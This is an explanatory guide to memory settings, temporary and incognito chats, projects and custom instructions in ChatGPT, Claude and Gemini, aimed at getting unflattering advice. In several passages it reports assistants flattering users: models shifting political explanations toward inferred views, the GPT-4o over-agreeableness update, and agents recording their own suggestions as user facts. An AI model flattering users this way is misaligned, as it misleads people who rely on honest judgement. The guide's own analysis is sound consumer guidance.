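Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks. Anthropic has also designed Claude not to save anything from a chat that used bank or other accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature, and not to search that chat later.

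This exclusion protects privacy better than it prevents memories from distorting answers. It should help with political explanations, because Claude's memory will not normally record how the user votes, although other details may still reveal it. But many of the memories that distorted answers in the experiments, such as a user's side of a quarrel with a flatmate, a mistaken belief about science or a founder's confidence in a plan, fall under none of the listed categories, so Claude can store them by default.

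### Pausing, resetting and searching in Claude

Users who turn off Claude's memory must choose between pausing and resetting it. A pause keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them or adding new ones. Conversations held during the pause stay out of memory even after the user ends it, whereas in ChatGPT such conversations may enter memory later. Ending a pause also brings back sensitive topics if the user had included them. A reset permanently deletes every entry, including the separate memories Claude keeps for projects.

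A pause suits a user who wants to try Claude without a profile for a month, while a reset suits one who has decided that the profile is wrong. Reading through the topics before a reset is worthwhile because the user can correct or delete a single bad entry and keep the rest.

Neither option covers everything from the past, because on paid plans Claude can also search old conversations. A separate switch, "Search and reference chats", controls this and is also on by default. The search normally runs when the user refers to an earlier discussion. It appears as a step in Claude's response, with links to the chats it found, so it is easier to notice than a stored memory. Still, a subscriber who pauses memory and then writes "let's continue where we left off" can bring the old material back. Users who don't want Claude to draw on past conversations at all need to have both switches off.

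Claude's ordinary chats also share one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing Claude longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Someone who asks Cowork to draft an update for their manager doesn't have to explain who the manager is, and whatever comes up during the task can appear in later chats. Cowork sessions on the user's own computer do not use memory. Claude Duet, a research preview for subscribers, can read and add to the memory that chats use.

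### Gemini: one setting for chats, another for Google's other apps

Gemini has two main sources of information about a user. *Memory*, which draws on the user's past conversations with Gemini, is on by default. Connections to other Google apps, such as Gmail and Photos, are off until the user agrees to them. Google's *Release Notes* introduced these connections in January 2026 under the name Personal Intelligence and stated that users would "decide exactly which apps to connect".

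Gemini's memory of past chats and its app connections are easy to confuse because their names overlap. When the chat setting launched in August 2025, 9to5Google found it listed as "Your past chats with Gemini" on a page called "Personal context". In March 2026 Google began renaming the feature "memories". By November the summary of what Gemini remembers from chats was in a settings menu called Personal Intelligence, the name Google had already given to the app connections. Google also advertises Personal Intelligence experiences with the line "Opt in and out as you please" and mentions managing past chats in the same passage, although the past chats setting is on by default.

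Memory turns the conversations in a user's Gemini activity into what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights". Google deletes this activity after 18 months by default, which should also limit how far back Memory can reach. The Keep Activity setting controls whether Google saves new chats there. It has also let Google train its models on those chats, so users who wanted Memory to use their new chats had to accept training too. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported on 17 November that an update over the following weeks would let users make the two choices separately.

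When Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers. Users who don't want Gemini to remember something can discuss it in a temporary chat or delete the chat containing it afterwards. ChatGPT users must also act to keep a diagnosis out of memory, while Claude's memory excludes it unless the user acts to include it.

Connected apps give Gemini access to much more than chats. In March 2026 they covered Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and related services), Photos, YouTube and Google's search services. By November Google had added Contacts and Wallet, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*. Search services include Maps, Shopping, Flights and Translate. Wallet can include payment methods and information from linked bank accounts. Users who agree to connect an app also give Gemini access to any data added to it later.

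Gemini both looks things up in this data and draws conclusions from it. Depending on the settings, it uses Google Photos to infer the user's interests, relationships to the people in the pictures and past locations, partly by matching the user's face with places and times. Woodward's warning about golf photos concerns this kind of inference. In March, connecting Photos required the user to turn on face grouping, identify their own face and let Google estimate missing locations. Opting in can therefore turn on analysis in Photos that the user had left off.

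### Which version of Gemini a user gets

Google introduced the two features country by country, and articles from early 2026 are already out of date. 9to5Google (2026) reported on 26 February that Memory, then called Past Chats, was reaching free users worldwide except in Europe. Europe followed later. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that the setting is on by default there, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe generally. Google's privacy notice names consent as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK data protection law, which raises the question of how Google obtains consent for a setting that is on by default.

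The European launch included learning from past chats and tools for importing memories but, unlike the American one, no personalization from Gmail, Photos or YouTube. About a month after opening those connections to all US users, Google announced that other countries would follow within weeks, according to PhoneArena's *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world*. Google's November page refers users to a list of eligibility requirements, so the surest way to check whether the connections are available is to look for "Connected Apps" in the settings.

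In March, Google restricted the app connections to adults with personal accounts, excluding work, school and supervised accounts. Google also barred under-18s from saving facts about themselves, according to an older help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

Gemini's tool for editing individual memories, the Memory summary, has the strictest official limits. It groups details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users change or remove them and see a history of changes. Officially, users must be in the US, be at least 18, have a paid plan, use Gemini in English, and have both Keep Activity and Memory turned on. But Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the US, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the mobile app. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) welcomes the summary for showing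 in one place what had been hard to track. Users without it can ask Gemini what it knows about them, though a chat answer is less useful than a page where they can delete details.

According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026), Gemini's voice mode, Gemini Live, has used memories of past chats and information from some connected apps since about June 2026. It follows the permissions the user set for typed chats.

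Gemini can draw on Memory, connected apps and instructions the user has saved. Turning off Memory and disconnecting apps are separate steps, and saved instructions last until the user deletes them. Disconnecting an app doesn't remove its information from past chats. If Gemini mentioned an email in a chat, for example, the information remains there, where Memory can still use it. In March, Google told users who wanted Gemini to forget something from an app to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contained the information. Even then, changes to a connected app's data may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

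### Bringing memories from another assistant

Google and Anthropic now let users who switch assistants bring over what their old one remembered, rather than start with an empty profile. Google launched its import tools in the US on 26 March 2026 and later in Europe. According to Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini gives the user a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves the details. Users can also upload their entire chat history as a ZIP file. Anthropic has an import tool for Claude and lets users export Claude's memory as a backup or for use elsewhere, but still calls the feature experimental.

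Importing saves a lot of repetition, and there is little reason not to import allergies, family names or a list of camera equipment. But it is a bad idea for someone who is changing assistants because the old one had become too agreeable. The summary contains the old assistant's conclusions about the user without the conversations behind them, so the new assistant cannot tell which ones began as guesses. Research on other systems has found that stored memories dropped the assistant's corrections and that agents recorded their own suggestions as facts about the user.

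Pasting a summary has one advantage over uploading a ZIP file, because the user sees the text before the second company does. The founder could keep "has eight months of savings" and cut "is a natural entrepreneur". Hardly anyone will read through a full chat history before uploading it.

Importing conversations also changes which company may train on them. Google saves imported memories and chats in the user's Gemini activity and may use them to improve its services, including by training models. Someone who opted out of training at OpenAI could partly undo that choice by uploading the same chats to Gemini, so it makes sense to check Gemini's training setting first. Google lets users delete imported chats one at a time or delete all the chats from one ZIP file together.

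### The account settings side by side

| | ChatGPT (October 2026) | Claude (November 2026) | Gemini (October and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On for personal accounts, according to an undated guide; improved memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for Free, Pro, Max and Ultra; for organizations, depends mainly on the date of creation | Memory on; connections to other Google apps off |
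| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail; varies by plan and region | Chats, projects and Cowork tasks in the cloud; paid plans can also search old chats | Past chats and imports; with consent, Workspace, Photos, YouTube, search services, Contacts and Wallet |
| Sensitive topics | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Left out unless the user opts in; a few categories never stored | Can enter memory if the user mentions them; connected apps may add more |
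| Item-level editing | Separate items in the older list; corrections to a summary in the newer version | Every topic open to editing or deletion | Through Memory summary, officially for adult US subscribers using English |
| Effect of switching off | Chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user switches back on | Pausing keeps the entries and resetting deletes them; chats from a pause stay out of memory; search has its own switch | Gemini stops personalizing from past chats; connected apps and saved instructions need separate action |

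## Keeping one conversation separate

Turning off memory for a whole account is a drastic way to get one impartial answer, because every other chat then loses details such as the user's allergies, camera equipment and manager's name. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also let users separate a single conversation or a group of them. The names of these modes can be misleading. ChatGPT can use all of the user's memory in a locked chat, even though the name suggests more isolation than turning memory off. The five questions about reading, writing, history, retention and training are a better way to compare the modes.

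### Two kinds of temporary chat in ChatGPT

OpenAI was still promising temporary chats without memory in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). An early OpenAI help page, *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, promised "a blank slate" but added that ChatGPT would still follow any custom instructions, so an instruction such as "Be encouraging" would have applied in temporary chats too.

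On 27 August 2026, OpenAI divided temporary chats into two kinds. Unpersonalized chats are stricter than the original because they also exclude custom instructions and plugins (add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other apps). Personalized chats can use custom instructions, plugins and memory, so they break the 2024 promise even though they are still called temporary chats.

ChatGPT's default personalization setting for temporary chats has apparently changed since the launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 27 August state that temporary chats are not personalized by default, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) found "Non-personalized" selected two days later. By about 19 October, OpenAI's help page on temporary chats no longer named a default and told users they could "turn personalization off" before starting. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, updated around 1 December, stated that personalization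 is "on by default for temporary chats". That sentence follows a table for Enterprise and Edu customers, so OpenAI may have meant only them, but the wording covers any account. The release notes from late August to 4 November announce no such change.

It is safest to assume that a new temporary chat is personalized until the menu shows otherwise. ChatGPT also keeps the last setting chosen, so someone who picks Personalized to plan a surprise party without leaving it in their history may find it still selected when they later want an unbiased opinion.

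The same update lets users save a temporary chat to their history. According to OpenAI, the chat then follows the account's settings for personalization and training, even if it began without personalization. The wording suggests that later replies in the chat can use memory, so a founder who saves an Unpersonalized critique and returns with a follow-up question may get a personalized reply. Saving may also add uploaded files to the user's ChatGPT file library. Users can avoid these effects by copying the useful part into a document outside ChatGPT instead of saving the chat.

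OpenAI does not train on any kind of temporary chat while it stays temporary. Temporary chats also work with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular task. If a GPT sends data to another company, the 30-day limit on OpenAI's own copy does not apply to that company, which may keep the data longer and use it for other purposes.

### Projects and locked chats in ChatGPT

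Some people want to keep a conversation but leave memory out of it. In *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, forum user zhuxioangkai asked OpenAI for a switch that would do this in a regular chat, mentioning client work, research and sensitive discussions. The undated reply was that ChatGPT had no such option and that a temporary chat came closest. The newer save button doesn't meet this need, because saving opens the chat to memory.

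The nearest substitute is a project set to *project-only memory*, an option OpenAI launched in August 2025. In such a project, ChatGPT uses neither the user's saved memories nor conversations from outside the project, and chats elsewhere can't draw on the project. Chats inside it can still draw on one another. Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, welcomed the option as the feature he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory. He had argued in May of that year that users need control over which older conversations the model considers.

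ChatGPT users once had to choose a project's memory setting when they created the project. Since 14 August 2026 they can change it later, unless they have shared the project. The change may take a few hours. Switching to project-only memory also removes the project's information from the memory ChatGPT uses elsewhere.

A project left on default memory provides much less isolation. According to OpenAI, on the Free, Go, Plus, Pro and Business plans, the project's chats can use saved memories and conversations from outside it, and outside chats can use the project's conversations. A user on a personal plan who creates a project called "Second opinion" and keeps the default memory setting has therefore grouped those chats without isolating them. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, chats inside and outside the project can't use each other's conversations, but project chats can still use saved memories.

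Project-only memory has some awkward conditions:

- It requires memory to be on for the account, so a user who has turned memory off must turn it back on first.
- Each project needs its own setting, because ChatGPT has no option that makes every project project-only.
- ChatGPT shows no list of what it remembers within a project. To stop it from using one conversation, the user has to delete that conversation or, where the settings permit, move it out.
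- Project instructions override the user's custom instructions, but for personal plans OpenAI doesn't spell out what happens if the project has none. A short, neutral line in the project's instructions should settle it.
- ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, is not available in these projects.

Shared ChatGPT projects always use project-only memory. In these projects, ChatGPT leaves out each member's own memories and custom instructions, but anything other members write or upload can shape the answers. The owner cannot switch a shared project back to default memory, even after removing everyone else.

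Locked chats, which OpenAI began releasing on 20 October 2026, instead protect a conversation from someone who picks up the user's phone. ChatGPT hides them from the regular history and search until the user enters a four-digit PIN or unlocks them with the device. OpenAI states that, with memory on, a locked chat can still read the user's regular memory, so locking does not help a user who wants an answer without their profile. Messages sent while the chat is locked do not personalize other chats, but anything ChatGPT remembered before the chat was locked stays in memory. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, the full conversation may enter memory too. Locking does not change how the conversation is retained or used for training.

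### Incognito chats and the memory switch in Claude

Claude has both the switch that the forum user wanted from OpenAI and a separate incognito chat. Both exclude memory, and they differ mainly in what happens to the conversation afterwards.

Incognito chats are available on every Claude plan. They neither use memory nor add to it, Anthropic does not train on them, and Claude cannot find them when it searches old conversations. But according to Anthropic, Claude can still read the user's personal preferences (Claude's version of custom instructions) and any custom styles. If the founder's preferences contain "I'm a founder at heart. Be encouraging", that text can still reach the model in an incognito chat. In this respect, Claude's incognito chat is more like ChatGPT's temporary chat of 2024 than today's Unpersonalized temporary chat.

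Anthropic doesn't say on its incognito page whether Claude can search old chats during an incognito chat. Subscribers who want to be sure it can't can turn off "Search and reference chats" beforehand, or at least avoid phrases such as "the plan we discussed".

Users cannot save a Claude incognito chat or reopen it after closing it, so they need to copy anything they want to keep. This is less convenient than ChatGPT's save button, but it prevents a careless click from making the chat a source for memory later. For users with the new Claude interface, Claude can't create files or run code in incognito chats, so it can't rebuild a revenue forecast as a spreadsheet there.

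A user who wants to keep the conversation can start an ordinary chat, open the "+" menu and turn off "Memory" before sending the first message. Claude then doesn't search past chats either. On the web and in the desktop app, a crossed-out icon next to the title shows that the chat ran without memory. The switch affects only memory, so preferences and styles presumably still apply. On paid plans, chat search can still find the conversation, so a discarded idea may come back when the user asks about the subject later.

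Employers can obtain incognito and temporary chats from work accounts, including private ones such as a chat about whether to resign. Owners of Claude Team and Enterprise accounts can export members' incognito chats, and Enterprise customers' retention rules may allow them to be kept for longer than 30 days. Eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers can obtain temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool.

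### What crosses the edge of a Claude project

In the older version of Claude's memory, each project's memory is separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. In the current version, Claude's chats in a project use that project's memory and what Claude remembers from chats outside projects, but not the memory of other projects. According to Anthropic, Claude saves new memories from these chats to the project and, if the user has memory turned on, can also refer to them in chats outside projects.

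If the founder works on the meal-kit plan in a Claude project, a complaint about the manager from an ordinary chat can affect advice in the project. The founder's hopes for the company can also turn up in a chat outside the project about whether to accept a promotion. Users who remember the older arrangement may not expect either effect.

Turning off "Use account memory", under Memory on the project's page, keeps the project's memory fully separate. This is Claude's closest equivalent to ChatGPT's project-only memory. Claude can search either the chats outside projects or those within one project, so the user can leave chat search on without linking the meal-kit project to chats outside it.

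A separate project has its own memory, which after three months of enthusiastic planning may bias answers toward the plan as much as the account's memory does. Claude has no incognito chats inside projects, but turning off "Memory" for a new chat excludes both the project's memory and the user's. The project's files and instructions presumably remain available, since they are not memory. A chat outside the project is the better choice for an independent verdict.

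### Gemini's switch for a single chat

In March 2026, Google offered subscribers in the US a switch called "Personal Intelligence" in the Tools menu of each chat. According to Google, when the switch is off, Gemini does not use past Gemini chats, connected apps or the user's saved instructions to personalize the chat. Turning the switch off therefore excludes more than Claude's incognito mode does.

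Users can turn Personal Intelligence off in the middle of a Gemini chat, while in ChatGPT and Claude they must make this choice before the first message. Turning it off at the start is better than turning it off mid-chat, because Gemini can still use the earlier part of the conversation. If its second reply mentioned the founder's savings and lifelong ambition, both are still in the context window when it writes the third. Gemini keeps the choice for that chat but turns personalization back on in the next one.

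Turning Personal Intelligence off stops Gemini from using stored personal information in a chat, but Google still saves the chat to the user's Gemini activity and may use it to personalize later conversations. A severe verdict in one chat could therefore affect the advice in another. This may be welcome, since the verdict is new information, but a user who is testing a rumour or asking for a friend may not want it remembered.

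Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates a personalized reply without personalization, so the user can see what difference the profile made. It works best on the first question in a chat, because later on the model probably still reads the earlier personalized replies.

Gemini users need a temporary chat to avoid saving a conversation to their account. Google recommends one for this purpose on its March help page but doesn't say whether temporary chats read memory, so it is safer to also turn off the Personal Intelligence switch if it appears there. Google was still rolling out the switch in March, and users without it may have to turn off Memory for the whole account and disconnect their apps during the conversation.

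### Safety summaries: context that memory settings don't remove

ChatGPT's safety exception, which applies whatever the user's settings, relies on *safety summaries*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter when the risk is high. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI restricts them to serious safety concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time. It distinguishes them from personalization and long-term memory. The exception also covers Unpersonalized temporary chats.

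The purpose of keeping earlier context is to catch risks that no single conversation reveals. For example, a man might write in one chat that he wants to hurt his former partner, then ask in a new chat the next day how to find out where somebody lives. That question is ordinary on its own, but given the earlier message, ChatGPT should refuse and try to calm the situation. If temporary chats removed that context, anyone who intended harm could get around the safeguard by opening one. People in a suicidal crisis also have good reasons to choose a private mode, and some of those who most need the protection would lose it.

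OpenAI tested the system on conversations that imitate high-risk cases. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, performance across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, it improved by 16% and 50% respectively, but those gains don't depend on carrying information between chats. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the results don't show how often the model responds safely. A 52% improvement could take safe responses from 25% to 38% or from 60% to 91%.

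OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a summary that wrongly recorded a novelist's murder scene as a personal wish could make ChatGPT guarded in a later chat without explanation. In ordinary conversations, testers showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries. This suggests that the summaries didn't make the replies worse, but the replies could still have differed.

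The announcement describes no way for users to read, correct or delete a safety summary, or to learn that one affected a reply. It doesn't define the "limited time" or specify whether a temporary chat can itself produce a summary that ChatGPT uses later. OpenAI may add other subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, and the system could then apply to more ordinary professional questions.

OpenAI could publish the retention period and its treatment of temporary chats without weakening the safeguard. There is a fair argument for not telling a person who plans violence exactly what ChatGPT has noted, because it would help them rephrase the request. The exception will rarely matter for a question about meal kits, though it could if the founder had written about suicidal thoughts during a bad month.

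### A fresh opinion on the meal-kit plan

Suppose the founder has discussed the meal-kit company with an assistant since March and now wants to know whether a stranger would think it a good idea. In all three products, the first step is to write a short description of the plan outside the assistant. Asking the old chat for a summary would be quicker, but the summary would probably include the assistant's own judgements, much as an imported memory does. A business plan that the assistant helped to draft would probably include them too.

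The description should include what an adviser would need, such as prices, expected costs, local competitors, the rent and the eight months of savings, and mark which numbers are guesses. The founder can leave out how long they have wanted this. "Tell me why this will work" invites encouragement in any mode, so the founder can instead ask what would have to be true for the company to break even before the savings run out.

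In ChatGPT, the founder opens a new chat, selects Temporary, chooses Unpersonalized and pastes the description as the first message. ChatGPT then doesn't use custom instructions or memory, and the only personal context from earlier conversations that OpenAI says it may still use is what the safety exception allows. It is better to copy the answer than to save the chat. For an enquiry lasting several weeks, a new project with project-only memory works better, as long as nobody moves the old planning chats into it, though later chats in that project will not be independent of earlier ones.

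In Claude, the founder first opens the settings and removes any preference or style that asks for warmth or describes them as an entrepreneur, because a preference left in place can reach the model. They then start an incognito chat outside the meal-kit project and paste the same text. To keep the answer in the history, they can use an ordinary chat with "Memory" turned off, but on a paid account, that conversation may later turn up in a search.

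In Gemini, the founder starts a new chat and turns off Personal Intelligence before typing anything. Gemini then doesn't use past chats, saved instructions or connected apps to personalize the reply. The conversation can still influence later ones, so if that would be a problem, the founder can use a temporary chat or delete the chat afterwards. If the founder has already asked the question in an ordinary chat, "Try without personalization" is a quick but less good option.

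Even with these steps, the founder's later messages in the same chat can influence the model's answers. If the founder responds to a discouraging answer by insisting that the plan is better than it sounds and that friends love the recipes, the model may agree by the fifth such message. If the first answer missed an important fact, the founder should add it to the description and ask again in another clean chat.

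An assistant can still flatter the user in a clean chat, as the models in the student study often did without any information about the person asking. Isolation removes only the additional influence of the founder's history.

### The modes side by side

The table gives the date of each company's description. "Account setting" means the chat follows the user's setting for ordinary chats. Legal duties can override the retention limits.

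| Mode | Reads | Writes to later chats | In the history? | Company's copy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Unpersonalized temporary chat (November 2026) | No memory, custom instructions or plugins; safety context in rare cases | No, unless saved | No, unless saved | Up to 30 days | No, unless saved |
| ChatGPT: Personalized temporary chat (November 2026) | Memory, custom instructions and plugins | No, unless saved | No, unless saved | Up to 30 days | No, unless saved |
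| ChatGPT: project with default memory (December 2026) | Saved memories and project chats; outside chats too, except on Enterprise and Edu | Yes; on Enterprise and Edu, other chats can't reference it | Yes, in the project | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Account setting; off by default for business and school workspaces |
| ChatGPT: project-only memory (December 2026) | Chats, files and instructions in the project | Only within the project | Yes, in the project | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | As above |
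| ChatGPT: locked chat (October 2026) | Regular memory | Not from messages sent while locked | Hidden until unlocked | As for regular chats | Account setting |
| Claude: incognito chat (November 2026) | No memory; preferences and styles still apply | No | No | 30 days; can be longer on Enterprise | No |
| Claude: chat with memory off (November 2026) | No memory or past chats; preferences presumably apply | Not through memory; chat search can find it on paid plans | Yes | As for ordinary chats | Account setting |
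| Claude: project with account memory on (November 2026) | Project memory and memory from chats outside projects | Yes, if memory is on | Yes, in the project | As for ordinary chats | Account setting |
| Claude: project with "Use account memory" off (November 2026) | Project memory only | Only within the project | Yes, in the project | As for ordinary chats | Account setting |
| Gemini: temporary chat (March 2026; retention from August 2025) | Not specified on the March help page | No | No | Up to 72 hours | Stays out of the saved activity that Google can train on |
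| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off (March 2026) | No past chats, saved instructions or connected apps; earlier messages in the same chat still count | Yes | Yes | As for ordinary chats | Account setting |
| Gemini: "Try without personalization" (March 2026) | Generates one reply again without personalization | Yes, as part of an ordinary chat | Yes | As for ordinary chats | Account setting |

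## Writing custom instructions

Memory settings and isolated chats limit the information a model has about the user. Custom instructions specify how it should answer, and they also apply in ordinary chats where the user takes no precautions. The founder's current instruction, "Be encouraging", discourages criticism. They could instead instruct the model to criticize every plan.

### What users can set in each assistant

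| Setting | Where it applies | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: custom instructions (late 2026) | All chats, except Unpersonalized temporary chats and some projects | 1,500 characters on Free and Go, 5,000 on other plans |
| ChatGPT: personality and characteristics (undated) | All chats, but only tone and format | Menu choices |
| Claude: Instructions for Claude (undated) | All conversations | None given |
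| Claude: project instructions (undated) | Chats in that project | None given |
| Claude: styles (May 2026) | Messages sent while the style is selected | None given |
| Gemini: saved info (older help page) | Gemini chats, unless switched off | None given |

The ChatGPT limits come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. An "Enable customization" switch turns the instructions off without deleting them. OpenAI contradicts itself on whether an edit also affects conversations that are already open, so it's best to test a new instruction in a new chat. If the user has connected a plug-in, ChatGPT may pass relevant parts of the instructions to its developer, so it's safer to leave out anything private.

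ChatGPT's personalities are ready-made tones: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis up or down. According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, but the sample replies on that page differ in more than tone. One sample question is whether someone is overthinking it when a message has gone unanswered for an hour. Friendly and Candid both answer "probably", while Efficient replies that "without more data you cannot conclude anything". Candid is meant for "gut checks on plans", which seems to suit the founder, though it is also described as encouraging.

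Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a field called "Instructions for Claude" that applies to the whole account, and separate instructions for each project. Claude also has styles, which change the form of its answers. The presets are Normal, Concise, Formal and Explanatory, and users can switch between them during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*. Claude can also create a style from samples of the user's writing. If a founder uploads a sales pitch as a sample, Claude's answers may sound like a sales pitch, so the instructions generated for the style are worth reading and editing.

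Gemini's equivalent is a list of short notes, such as Google's examples "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini usually adds a "Your saved info" label to answers that use the notes, though the label is sometimes wrong. For a single kind of task, users can create a Gem, a version of Gemini with its own instructions. Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini can expand a few words into full instructions, which the user should then check for anything they didn't ask for. Collab365's *Google spreads Gemini custom instructions across Gmail Sheets Slides Drive and Chat* reports that Google has also extended personal instructions for Gemini to those five apps.

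### Which instruction wins

Instructions from different sources can conflict. OpenAI ranks them in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is also the developer, so only OpenAI's instructions rank above a user's custom instructions. Custom instructions set in ChatGPT don't apply in other companies' apps.

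A low-ranking instruction can still have a strong effect, because most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes these defaults from hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, which neither users nor developers can override. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. Tone and style are weaker defaults, which the model may adjust in response to hints. A user who writes in slang may therefore get slang back, but their apparent politics should not change the content of an answer.

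Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the October 2026 edition left this order essentially unchanged. The new edition also covers memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If the founder writes "Do not encourage me", that should outweigh any impression from a year of chats that they enjoy encouragement.

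Anthropic and Google don't rank users' instructions this way in their help pages, but Google refuses to save a note that appears to break its terms of service.

### Facts about the user and instructions about method

Custom instructions can describe the user, as in "I am a libertarian economist," or tell the model what to do, as in "give the strongest case against my view first." Both can go in the same settings field, but the model has to infer from a description how it should respond.

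The description has a legitimate use, since an economist doesn't need a price floor explained. But the model can also infer from it which conclusion the user would probably like. If the user asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the model can agree with them without being asked to. In the student study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini shifted their political explanations toward users' views when they had inferred those views correctly. If a user writes "libertarian" in their custom instructions, the model doesn't need to infer their politics.

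The instruction about method is meant to prevent this, but it has two weaknesses. The model can follow it only if it knows the user's view, and revealing that view invites flattery. The word "first" also specifies only the order, so a model can follow the instruction by opening with a weak objection, spending three paragraphs refuting it and then agreeing with the user.

Both lines work better without the user's allegiance. "I have a degree in economics" is enough for the model to choose the right level. "Give the best case for each main position" asks for opposing arguments without revealing the user's side. A user who wants their own view attacked can ask the neutral question first, then reveal the view and compare the attack with the first answer.

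The same goes for the founder. An adviser needs to know "I have never run a food business" but not "I'm a founder at heart."

### Does asking for criticism help?

OpenAI tried an instruction against flattery on all its users in April 2025, after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too eager to please. It replaced a system prompt instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while it withdrew the model. The change was an emergency fix, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the instruction helped. But OpenAI did not rely on the instruction alone, even though it could place it above anything a user writes. A similar instruction from a user is likely to help only to a limited extent if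 the model's training favors flattery.

Instructions can also make a model agree more with the user. Jain and colleagues suspected that their short memory profiles raised agreement so much because the profiles came with an instruction to personalize. A custom instruction such as "Be encouraging" may well have the same effect, though the user can easily delete it.

Telling a model to be careful with memory can also make it worse at useful personalization, as Xiang and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A broad instruction such as "ignore everything about me" could have a similar effect, for instance when the founder asks how long their savings will last.

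An instruction to criticize can also make an assistant's objections nearly uninformative. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all business plans are bad, and an assistant without special instructions objects to 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A plan that draws an objection then has a 75% chance of being bad, up from 50% before the assistant reviewed it. Now suppose the user writes "always find the flaws", and the assistant objects to every bad plan and 95% of the good ones. A plan that draws an objection now has only a 51% chance of being bad, so the user gets more criticism but learns almost nothing from it.

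Blanket disagreement also does harm when the user is right. Bensal and colleagues saw models correct some of their errors by deferring to someone who knew better, and an assistant told to resist its user would lose some of those corrections. It is therefore better to ask for a standard of judgement than for a fixed amount of criticism. For example, "Tell me what would have to be true for this to work" allows a favourable answer, unlike "tell me why this will fail".

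### An instruction not to look is only a request

Some users try to keep their chats separate with custom instructions. In the OpenAI forum thread *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, several people complained that a switch had disappeared after they went back to the older list of saved memories. They wanted ChatGPT to use the saved memories without drawing on other conversations, which the switch had allowed. OpenAI's support first told one of them that the option was still there. The user replied with screenshots showing that it was missing on Android, the PC app and the web, and support later conceded that there seemed to be an issue.

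As a workaround, another participant suggested telling ChatGPT, in both saved memories and custom instructions, to treat every conversation as isolated and not to use information from other chats unless asked. The same person warned that this was no technical guarantee, and someone else expected the model to stop following the instructions in long conversations. A user later reported that, despite such instructions, ChatGPT kept inserting theories from an unrelated chat into a research project. The theories were in neither the user's saved memories nor the project's files. The user had resorted to moving unrelated chats into a project with project-only memory, and moving them out whenever they were needed elsewhere.

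This can happen because the instruction doesn't stop the software from searching old chats and adding passages from them to the context window, though one forum post can't show how often it does. The model then receives the passages along with an instruction to disregard them, and has to process them in order to ignore them. It may usually manage this. A working switch keeps the passages from reaching the model at all, because it acts earlier, when the software assembles the context window.

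The switch and a written instruction also fail differently. If ChatGPT uses old chats with the switch off, that is a bug OpenAI can find and fix, but a model that gives too little weight to one instruction among thousands of sentences is working as language models ordinarily do. The user may not notice either failure, because old material can shape a judgement without appearing in the reply. The people in the thread noticed the leak only because the theories were obviously out of place.

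Instructions are good enough for tone, format and the order of arguments, where the user can see whether the model has followed them. A user who wants to keep information out of an answer needs a control that withholds it from the model.

### How far users may ask for a slanted voice

Sometimes a user wants a biased answer, for example to practise for a debate or to see how a committed opponent would attack a plan. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user who writes "I am a libertarian economist" should therefore get the same objective answer as anyone else, unless they add an explicit request such as "Answer as a libertarian economist would."

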